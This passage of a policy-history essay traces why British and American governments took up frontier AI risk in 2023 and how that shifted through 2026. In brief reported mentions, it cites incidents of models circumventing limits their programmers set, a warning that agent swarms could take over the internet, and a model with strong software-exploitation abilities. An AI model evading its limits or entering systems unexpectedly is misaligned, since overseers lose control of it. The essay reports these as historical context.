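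The spokesman's statement that the government was aware of the risks is weak evidence of concern, because he was unlikely to say otherwise. But he made it five weeks before Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies, so they cannot have introduced the subject to Downing Street at that meeting.

By 19 May Sunak himself sounded more cautious. The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) called his comments on the way to Japan "a hardening in tone". The dangers in that report were still lost jobs and disinformation, not extinction. His spokesman said that no country could solve the problem alone and that "the starting point for us is safety".

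Fox News reported that Biden told the executives he met in Washington in early May that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), released on 23 May, stated that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", and that these were hard to quantify and needed more research. The passage is one short paragraph in a long plan, and follows several pages on bias, privacy and fairness. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, notes that the plan includes text from the 2016 and 2019 versions, so the concern may not have been new. Also on 23 May, in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), the White House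 asked the public for comments to help it prepare a national AI strategy.

In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, Biden (2023) told cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office. He said some of them were very worried that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". He did not say when they had met or what he had decided afterwards. In the same speech he called climate change an "existential threat", and he spoke at much greater length about competition with China. By June, then, Biden had certainly heard the fear that humans could lose control of AI, but he had not yet based a policy on it.

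### Earlier warnings in private

*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, describes earlier private contacts that would considerably change the order of events. Dunn writes that Henry de Zoete, a former Vote Leave campaigner who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, about a warning that OpenAI and Anthropic had given officials in Washington. The warning was that the companies could not fully explain how their models behaved or say how dangerous the models were. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023, according to Dunn, Altman met Sunak and played the prime minister a convincing fake of his own voice.

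If Dunn is right, companies were warning both governments before the white paper came out, and Sunak had met Altman months before their well-known meeting in May. That would support the view that companies steered the governments, because the public documents alone don't show whether executives spoke to Sunak before his officials began to talk about extreme risk.

Dunn's account warrants caution, however, because most of the sources were anonymous and were recalling events from three years earlier. Other press reports put de Zoete's appointment as an AI adviser in June 2023, and if he arrived then, the briefing he arranged came too late to have started the government's turn to frontier AI risk. The reported warnings were also milder than the later policy. Hearing that a company doesn't understand its own model gives a minister a reason to worry, but it doesn't tell him that the model could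 end humanity, and a faked voice suggests a risk of fraud. Even if Sunak heard all this in the winter, his ministers still published a white paper in March that put growth first.

Dunn also reports that Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, about superintelligence "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch. Hinton's most pressing concern was persuasion. He reportedly pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do. A meeting that winter would be the earliest known contact between Hinton and the British government. But "shortly after" could also mean May 2023, when Hinton had left Google and was giving similar warnings widely.

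### Three accounts of 24 May

Chloe Smith, standing in as science secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, joined Sunak for his meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement published the same day, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This is the firmest evidence about the meeting, because the participants agreed on it at the time. It does not show who raised existential threats or how long the group discussed them.

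Later accounts of the meeting differ. TIME, relying on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, reported in January 2025 that the conversation began politely with talk of economic opportunities before Sunak turned it to risk. In this version he took the lead throughout, asking the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, inviting them to a summit that Britain was already planning, and getting each of them to promise early access to new models. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the executives discussed how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

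Both versions could be true, since Sunak could have raised the dangers and the executives could then have encouraged him to host a summit. But they differ on whether the companies steered Sunak. Both are also flattering, since a former official would like to remember a prime minister who confronted the industry, and an executive would like to remember proposing something that turned out well.

TIME's account has a further problem with dates. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after Sunak is supposed to have asked about it. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

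- **He had seen an advance copy.** The center confirmed each signature before publication, so the text must have been circulating among signatories by late May, and one of them or an adviser could have shown it to Downing Street. Nobody has said publicly that this happened.
- **He was asking about another letter.** The pause letter had been public since March. But it did not compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and none of the three executives had signed it.
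- **The sources misremembered the date.** They were speaking long after the meeting, and may have merged it with a later conversation or with what Sunak said in June.

Sunak himself blurred the order of these events within two weeks. According to City AM's *Sunak in DC*, he told Sky News in Washington that AI's creators had compared its risks with nuclear war and pandemics, and that this was "why I've actually been bringing the companies together". But he had brought the three companies together before their leaders' statement came out. He may have been thinking of a draft he had seen in May, or he may have put the events in the order that made the best story.

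Which possibility is true matters most for judging the influence of the scientists' warnings. If Sunak had an advance copy of their statement, it was already affecting him in May, and his question would be good evidence that it worried him. If the sources misremembered, nobody knows what led him to raise the subject, although his remarks on the way to Japan suggest that he had been thinking about safety for at least a week.

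### The idea of a summit

The House of Lords committee had suggested a London summit in 2018, but it is unclear who revived the idea in 2023. According to TIME, the British government was planning the summit before the executives arrived. The joint statement of 24 May offers some support for this, since Sunak told his guests that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" on guardrails and linked this to what leaders had just agreed at the G7.

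Neither Sunak nor the executives mentioned a summit in their joint statement. The omission is equally consistent with Sunak saving the news for his trip to Washington two weeks later and with his having only just heard the suggestion. TIME's detail that Britain was planning to host the meeting "that November" may partly reflect hindsight, because even on 7 June the government promised only a summit in the autumn.

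Officials kept talking to the industry in the meantime. Sunak met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 26 May to discuss what Downing Street called "striking the right balance", as the Jersey Evening Post reported. Smith then invited executives from companies such as Palantir, Stability AI and the driverless-car firm Wayve to Downing Street. The UK Government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*, published on 2 June, lists Britain's "global leadership in AI governance and regulation" among the subjects. Smith told the executives the window for action was narrow. The published account does not mention a summit either, though one was announced five days later.

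Sunak announced the summit before his talks with Biden, so the two leaders did not come up with it in that meeting. The Guardian's *Sunak and Starmer race to update AI policy as technology surges ahead* (2023) describes him as lobbying Biden to put Britain at the centre of efforts to agree global principles. The newspaper also wrote that Sunak, who used to speak enthusiastically about AI's opportunities, had been on "something of a re-education course", meeting executives and talking about existential risks. Downing Street described the summit as a chance for "like-minded countries" to come together, according to City AM. China, which was later included, does not easily fit that description, so officials had probably not settled the guest list. A plan this loose could have existed for months, or a few officials could have put it together in the eight days after the extinction statement.

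### How the taskforce changed

The taskforce began as an attempt to catch up. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the government's AI Council, a group of outside experts, sent ministers a memo urging them to quickly build national capability in foundation models. The council's *The UK Foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) describes the memo. Ministers first announced the taskforce in March in the UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update to Britain's security and foreign policy. In its foreword, Sunak wrote about competition between states, China's ambitions and the threat from Russia. Those concerns help explain the word "sovereign" in the taskforce's original aims. Rivalry with other countries therefore helps explain why Britain created the taskforce, but not why the taskforce later changed direction.

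On 24 April ministers planned to spend the first £100 million on computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with pilot projects within six months. But safety was more prominent in the plan than the phrase "sovereign capabilities" suggests. In the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the "safety and reliability" of these systems and that the taskforce would prioritise this, but her reason was to win users' trust.

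By 18 June, safety had taken on a broader meaning. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the taskforce the job of studying the risks of AI and informing international guardrails. The taskforce's early access to the companies' models would help it build better tests. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that made foundation models or tools for testing their safety. Ministers still hoped for growth and better public services, but the announcement no longer mentioned the pilot projects.

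The change had begun by 24 May, before the extinction statement came out and almost four weeks before the government announced Hogarth's appointment. In a joint statement that day, the government still wanted the companies to help the taskforce improve public services, but added that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety which will inform international approaches". This timing makes it difficult to attribute the change to the extinction statement or to Hogarth, although he may have influenced ministers informally before his appointment. Matt Clifford is a better candidate among the advisers, because the government had named him on 24 April to advise on the taskforce's development until it found a chair.

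The summit then gave the taskforce a deadline. In June the government described safety research as a key focus for the coming months "in the run up to" the meeting. Having invited other governments to discuss dangerous models, it needed people who could test them and report the results. Whoever persuaded Sunak to hold a summit therefore also did much to change the taskforce, perhaps unintentionally.

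### Testing the explanations against the dates

The table below applies the hoop and smoking-gun tests to this sequence.

| Explanation | What must be true | Result | Closest thing to a smoking gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI models | Officials knew of the new models before they changed course | Passes | None: the white paper also followed both releases |
| Company influence | Executives warned leaders before officials spoke of extreme risk | Passes if Dunn's dates are right; otherwise doubtful | Executives arguing for a summit on 24 May, reported second-hand |
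| Safety advisers | Advisers were in place before the taskforce changed | Passes for Clifford and doubtful for Hogarth | None |
| Scientists' warnings | Sunak knew of the warnings before he announced the summit | Passes | His question about the extinction statement, which has a date problem |
| Rivalry with China | Security concerns shaped AI policy before the summit | Passes | None: Downing Street named only disinformation after the GCHQ briefing |
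| Political ambition | Sunak wanted to lead internationally before he announced the summit | Passes | None |

The order of events doesn't clearly rule out any of the explanations, partly because almost any cause that people still take seriously was present in London by the end of May. It does rule out some stronger versions of them. The 24 May meeting cannot have been the first time Downing Street heard of existential risk. The extinction statement cannot have started the taskforce's move towards safety, and Hogarth cannot have started it as chair.

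The nearest thing to conclusive evidence suggests that companies prompted the summit and that scientists prompted Sunak's concern about extinction. Both claims rest on recollections of the same private meeting, published a year or more later. An official minute of that meeting could considerably strengthen either explanation. It could also show that Sunak had decided on a summit before the meeting began.

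The dates are weaker evidence about Washington, because by mid-June the Biden administration had listened to warnings and asked for comments but had not yet committed to a policy on catastrophic risk. They do suggest that neither government simply copied the other. American officials put existential risk in their research plan the day before Sunak discussed it with the executives, and documents of that length take months to prepare.

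The order of events does not show what caused two of the British government's steps. Between 30 May and 7 June, Sunak read the extinction statement, prepared for his trip to Washington and decided to announce a summit. He may have been alarmed, or he may have needed something to announce, and the dates are consistent with both. The change in the month before 24 May is even harder to explain. At the start of that month, ministers talked about safety mainly as a way to win customers' trust, and by the end they wanted to inform international rules. In between, Hinton left Google, Biden met the chief executives, Altman asked the Senate for licences and the G7 leaders discussed AI in Japan, while Clifford advised on the taskforce throughout. Hinton's resignation and the G7 meeting were less than three weeks apart, which leaves historians too little time to separate their effects by looking at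 what Sunak said in between.

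## What earlier years, other governments and later reversals show

Comparisons with other years and other governments can help separate the possible causes where dates a few weeks apart cannot, because only some of the same influences were present in those cases. If think tanks pressed a government for a decade and it did nothing, their pressure was not enough by itself. A government that took up the same dangers while those think tanks were out of favour would show that their pressure was not necessary either.

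Four cases allow this kind of comparison: Britain before 2023, other governments in 2023, London and Washington in 2025, and Washington in 2026. The cases are few, each differs from the spring of 2023 in many ways at once, and they are not fully separate because governments copy one another. A comparison can discredit the claim that one cause explains the whole shift, but it can seldom show how much that cause contributed.

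### Britain before ChatGPT

Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about catastrophic AI risk to about 2012. Over the next ten years Britain had most of what people now credit for the change in 2023. DeepMind was in London, Hawking and Bostrom had published their warnings, and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were urging officials to take extreme risks seriously. Prime ministers also wanted Britain to lead. In 2017 Theresa May's government promised that the country would lead the world in the "safe and ethical use" of data and AI.

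Parliament and ministers nevertheless focused mostly on bias, privacy and jobs in those years. A Commons committee said in 2016 that it was worried about biased systems but wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a Lords committee proposed a London summit, fearing that Britain would otherwise become "a passive observer", but no summit followed. People later attributed much the same motive to Sunak.

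Boris Johnson came closest to the language of 2023 in a 2019 speech to the United Nations, when he wondered whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No policy followed immediately. His government's 2021 National AI Strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and only a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic dangers. In July 2022, ministers told regulators to leave hypothetical risks alone. By 2021, people worried about extreme risks could evidently get a passage into a government strategy, but they could not yet secure a budget or a summit.

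This weakens any explanation that relies on advisers, eminent scientists or national ambition alone, because Britain had all three earlier and did not turn to frontier AI risk. It supports the view that new models mattered, since the most obvious thing missing was a chatbot that anyone could use.

However, surprise at what AI can do doesn't determine how a government responds. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go in 2016, the British government carried on much as before and did not start worrying about catastrophe. China treated the British company's achievement as a reason to catch up. Ritchie and colleagues write that the victory encouraged Chinese investment in advanced AI and gave impetus to China's national plan for the technology.

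Another weakness of the comparison is that the AI safety community was smaller and had fewer contacts in government before 2023. May and Johnson were also busy with Brexit, and Johnson then had a pandemic to manage. Sunak became prime minister a month before ChatGPT's release and created a new department for science and technology in February 2023. A larger AI safety community, a more interested prime minister and a new department might have produced some change without ChatGPT, though probably more slowly.

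### Brussels and Tokyo in 2023

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by how people would use them and set strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing. Governments were already arguing about how to treat general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT made the question much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put separate duties on the developers of foundation models.

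European leaders also heard the warnings about extinction. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in her annual speech to the Parliament that September, and proposed an international panel of experts a month before Sunak did. But she presented the AI Act, which the EU was already writing, as a model for the rest of the world rather than starting a separate policy on catastrophic risk.

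The main resistance came from inside the EU. In November, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The governments were trying to protect their own companies from such a law. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising young developers, had lobbied against strict duties.

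They only partly succeeded. In December negotiators agreed to put transparency duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on those that posed a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU, which had emphasised catastrophe least in 2023, ended up with stricter rules for frontier developers than Britain or America. Ritchie and colleagues also note that the EU, unlike Britain, regulated the development of frontier AI as well as its use.

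The shock therefore seems to explain why all three turned to general-purpose models that year, but not how each responded. The EU already had a bill in progress and amended it, while Sunak had no bill and wanted something the EU did not already have. This supports the political explanation for Britain's choice of a summit.

The EU is an awkward comparison, though. It cannot change direction as quickly as a prime minister, because the Parliament and most member governments must agree to its laws. Its treaties also leave national security to those governments. The Commission had no equivalent of GCHQ or the White House's national security staff that it could ask what a hostile state could do with a powerful model.

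Japan is a better match in this respect, because it is a single state with its own security officials. Its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, also met the industry early. He received Altman in Tokyo on 10 April 2023, six weeks before Sunak met the three chief executives. Kishida was chairing the G7 that year, which gave him an international forum and a reason to want an achievement there.

At their meeting in Hiroshima in May, the G7 leaders started a joint process on generative AI. They listed its subjects as copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, and did not include weapons or loss of control. By 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 had agreed a voluntary code in which they asked developers to test whether their models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, assist hackers or copy themselves. Japan set up its own safety institute the following February.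 Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* counts it among seven that followed Britain's in the next two years.

Japan had the new models, an early meeting with Altman and a leader with an international role, yet its first response was about ordinary harms. Extreme harms entered the discussion over the summer and autumn, while London and Washington were taking them up. That suggests that the focus on catastrophe came from somebody in those two capitals and that other governments then borrowed it. But the G7 code was a joint text, and nobody outside the negotiations can easily tell which country asked for which clause.

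### The retreat of 2025

By early 2025 the leading models were far better than GPT-4 at mathematics, science and programming, but policy in both countries became less strict. This suggests that better models do not by themselves make governments more worried about catastrophe.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their competitors, according to Platformer. Critics on the left had made the same charge of regulatory capture against Sunak's policy, and the US vice president was now using it to argue for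 less policy.

In June the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the White House published an action plan that described AI as a race for "global dominance" and proposed to win it by removing rules. Rachovitsa adds that the agency in charge of CAISI told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

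The obvious difference from 2023 was who held power and whom they listened to. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left shortly after Trump took office. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that he said spread fear to capture regulation. Scientists were still speaking out, and Bengio's international report on AI safety came out that January. The companies still had access to the White House, and China was at least as strong a competitor as before. Sacks and his colleagues treated that competition as a reason to drop safety rules, which fits the possibility that rivalry can be used to argue for or against such rules.

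This comparison damages the simple version of the capability shock explanation, in which any government would have responded to GPT-4 roughly as Biden's did. It doesn't refute a more careful version, in which governments respond to surprises rather than to steady improvement. No American model released in early 2025 startled officials as ChatGPT had. The surprise that winter came from China, where DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, which made falling behind look like the more urgent danger.

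Trump also reversed many of Biden's other policies, on subjects from climate to immigration, so the end of this one might have had little to do with anyone's views on AI. Britain is a useful comparison because its Labour government had no adviser like Sacks and had won the July 2024 election with a large majority and a promise to regulate the most powerful models. It still did not introduce the promised law, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa attributes the change to Britain aligning itself with American priorities. If she is right, a medium-sized ally's foreign policy can outweigh both the state of the technology and the views of its own experts.

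However, Rachovitsa overstates how far Britain retreated. She argues that both institutes came to focus only on security, and she gives good evidence that the British one removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individuals from its public material. But Sunak had already left bias and discrimination to other forums in 2023. An institute focused on the risks of weapons and hacking still does much of what he set it up to do, and by her own account it kept the world's largest team for testing advanced models. Britain gave up the broad meaning of safety that Harris had defended in London more completely than it gave up the fear of extreme misuse.

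The two governments also proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, but the other members refused. The head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

### Mythos and the American turn of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public and instead offered access to about 50 companies. When Anthropic proposed raising the number to about 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer. Within a month, the administration, which had earlier dismissed safety as hand-wringing, was considering a formal government review of new models before release.

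The Trump administration's reversal is the best evidence from the four comparisons that a new model can change a government's mind. Trump's officials had mocked concern about frontier AI risk and built part of their reputation on opposing it, but they took it up within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it.

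Anthropic also had poor relations with the administration, so it is unlikely to have won officials over by charm. In February it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". Officials were still defending that decision in court when they began to worry about Mythos. They relied on Anthropic for the first news of what the model could do, but they could soon judge for themselves. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

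The AI safety community also had few allies in the administration. That spring, CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its new director and dismissed him within days. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them of the appointment. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the energy department during Trump's first term. So an American government could turn towards testing frontier models while excluding people with ties to the AI safety community, whom Biden's government had not excluded.

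Several other things had changed by April, though:

- **Advisers.** Sacks lost his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. The Verge's Tina Nguyen, quoted in The Week's *AI*, counts this among three causes of the shift, because Silicon Valley had one less way to make its case to the president.
- **Other governments.** Her other two causes are Mythos itself and the fact that foreign countries had begun to write their own rules.
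- **The Pentagon's quarrel.** Klare thinks the dispute with Anthropic made officials less willing to leave decisions about AI to private companies.
- **The mood.** The head of an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards told The New York Times in February, two months before the announcement, that "the political winds have shifted in our direction".

If the political mood had shifted by February, Mythos sped up a change that had already begun. But the campaigner who described that shift had a reason to sound confident, and there was no plan for a federal review of new models until after April.

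### From a cancelled ceremony to a signed order

Administration officials were arguing over whether the commerce department or the security agencies should test AI models. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Goldman reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. A few days later staff removed the announcement from the website on unexplained orders, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

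On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that new AI models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, so this would have meant requiring a licence to release a model. The president's chief of staff and Sacks both played down the remark, and Hassett soon said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". Sacks argued that the danger came less from American laboratories than from Chinese models, which would have similar hacking capabilities within about six months, and that the government should secure its own systems in the meantime.

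By the third week of May the White House had a much milder order ready. Companies could choose to show a new model to the government up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to watch him sign it on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some guests were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks phoned the president that morning and warned him that a voluntary review could become, in effect, a licensing requirement. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the same few hours, and quotes a source as saying that the president "just hates regulation".

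Trump also faced pressure to act. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, reportedly led a group of officials who wanted the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory tests. Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation and eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

The new text was nearly identical to the old one, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sacks, who by then held only an advisory post, could stop a ceremony with a telephone call, and he and his allies may have won a shorter review, but they could not stop the order. The American events of 2023 fit a similar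 pattern fairly well. The shock best explains why the government acted, while the influence of people with access to the president explains more of what it did.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. But later that month, the government kept two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government had to use export law because America had no safety law for AI. Biden never blocked a model, though Trump's officials had accused him of overregulating AI.

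### The September refusal and the accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei warned in an essay that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. He called on his competitors to slow down together and on democratic governments to coordinate safety standards. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

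If leaders simply followed the industry or its experts, this appeal should have worked, because it was more united and more specific than any that Sunak or Biden had received. Trump rejected it the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that, speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that whoever won AI would win. He later called the fears "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who also thought they were overblown. Sacks again accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping.

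Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the companies' promises as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" (The Guardian, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026).

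On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force added deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

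| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | The accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Legal duty to report | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those the NSA's director judges to be advanced hackers | Those of six companies |
| Who checks them | Companies, which report their tests | The government, for up to 30 days | Companies and auditors they hire |
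| Main dangers | Weapons, hacking, evading human control | Hacking | Includes models entering systems unexpectedly |

The companies got a remedy close to what they had offered, though not the slowdown. In his essay, Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. As with the promises of July 2023, the companies were much more successful at shaping the remedy than at persuading a president to accept one he disliked.

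It is harder to say why Trump signed anything so soon after calling the danger a hoax. Amodei may have hurried him, but senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). They were probably preparing some plan before the essay appeared.

Trump also had a political reason that Biden and Sunak had lacked. In 2023 hardly any voters named AI as an important national problem. By September 2026 it was a major issue in the approaching congressional elections, partly because of anger about data centres, and Trump's approval rating was at a record low. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites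 another in which 74% said they did not trust AI executives. Yet the accord leaves much of the checking to those executives, and a president thinking only of votes might have chosen a stricter agreement.

### A different kind of shock

GPT-4 could not do what officials feared, so in 2023 someone had to persuade ministers that later models would be more dangerous. In 2026 the NSA could see for itself that Mythos had the abilities they feared. The American turn in 2026 is therefore good evidence that a demonstrated danger can move even a hostile government, but much weaker evidence that an impressive chatbot could have done so without help from advisers, scientists or executives.

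The June order also focuses on the kind of danger Mythos had shown. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, tells officials to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and leaves out biological weapons and the loss of human control. Biden's order named all three dangers when no model had strong capabilities in any of these areas. If governments left to themselves respond to dangers that have already appeared, Biden's longer list most likely reflects the influence of people who had been studying those dangers for years.

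The December agreement complicates this a little. It commits the companies to monitoring the "alignment" of their models so that the models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a modest version of the old worry about control. That worry had entered American policy in 2023 as a prediction, but by the time it returned in 2026, officials had incidents to point to. Klare mentions models that had circumvented the limits their programmers set, and lists such behaviour among the reasons the administration changed its mind.

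Trump's officials also inherited from Biden an agency that tested models, and AI companies already knew how to work with it. The New York Times, quoted by Platformer, reported that one of the schemes the officials considered resembled Britain's. The British institute was among the first to examine Mythos. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, called it the only government agency that Anthropic had trusted with the model, though the NSA evidently had it too. Without the institutes that Sunak and Biden founded, Trump's officials might have been just as alarmed by Mythos but less sure how to respond.

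## Why participants and scholars disagree

People who accept the same dates and documents still disagree about what caused the 2023 turn. Often they are answering different questions or relying on different evidence. Some also have a stake in the answer, or let their opinion of the policy influence where they look for its cause.

### Different questions

Haydn Belfield and the journalist Laurie Clarke could both be right, although their accounts seem to conflict. Clarke reported that people linked to effective altruism had shaped Sunak's plans, which bears mainly on why the British government concentrated on extreme dangers. Belfield said that his side had become no more persuasive and that circumstances had changed, which bears mainly on why the government acted in 2023 rather than earlier. An argument that had no effect on ministers in 2021 could have had a large effect once they had used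 ChatGPT.

Scholars have also asked different questions about the release of ChatGPT. Cheung asked why Britain changed its approach to AI afterwards, and looked for the answer in the ideas that ministers accepted. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, asked who gained power from the release, and concluded that the largest technology companies did.

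Khanal and colleagues used John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which problems, proposals and politics develop as separate "streams" until somebody joins them. They added a technology stream, centred on the companies, and concluded that the companies exert influence in every stream, mainly to serve their own interests. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) later developed this into a general account of the companies' role. Kingdon used "policy entrepreneur" to mean someone who invests time or money in getting a favoured proposal adopted.

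This work supports the view that companies were well placed to influence policy in 2023. It does less to explain why Britain focused on extreme risks, because a company can gain from a choice it did not cause. A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that a historian can look back at almost any change in policy and find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood. Scholars have also had little time to test the theory on AI. *Looking through a policy window*, an article on how AI reaches the political agenda, notes that researchers had rarely applied it to technology policy.

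### Different evidence

The explanation can depend on the evidence used, as with Biden's executive order. Axios' columnists relied on private conversations with senior officials and concluded that the desire to beat China motivated every move. Buchanan, speaking publicly, played down the order's security content.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the text instead. *Securitisation* is the scholars' term for the process by which people come to treat a subject as a matter of security, which can then justify exceptional measures. They took 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific groups and news outlets, and labelled passages using a list of 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "militarization". They then compared Biden's order with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the panel that had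 warned about China:

| Share of all labels in the document | Security commission | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that it presented AI as a contest with an enemy, while Biden presented AI as a source of future harm that government could manage. They put the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in a separate group because it described a threat to all humanity and compared it with nuclear war. They also argue that the order's reporting duty resembled ordinary regulation, since governments ask makers of medicines and aircraft for similar information.

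These figures support Buchanan's description of the order, but they don't refute the officials who spoke to Axios. An official who wanted the order because of China might still have written it in the language of risk management, especially since it placed duties on American companies. The counts also depend on each document's purpose, since a president telling agencies to write rules will say more about regulation than a commission on national defence will. The private conversations are more direct evidence of the officials' motives, but outsiders can't check them.

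Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which words appeared within about 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly linked to "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones.

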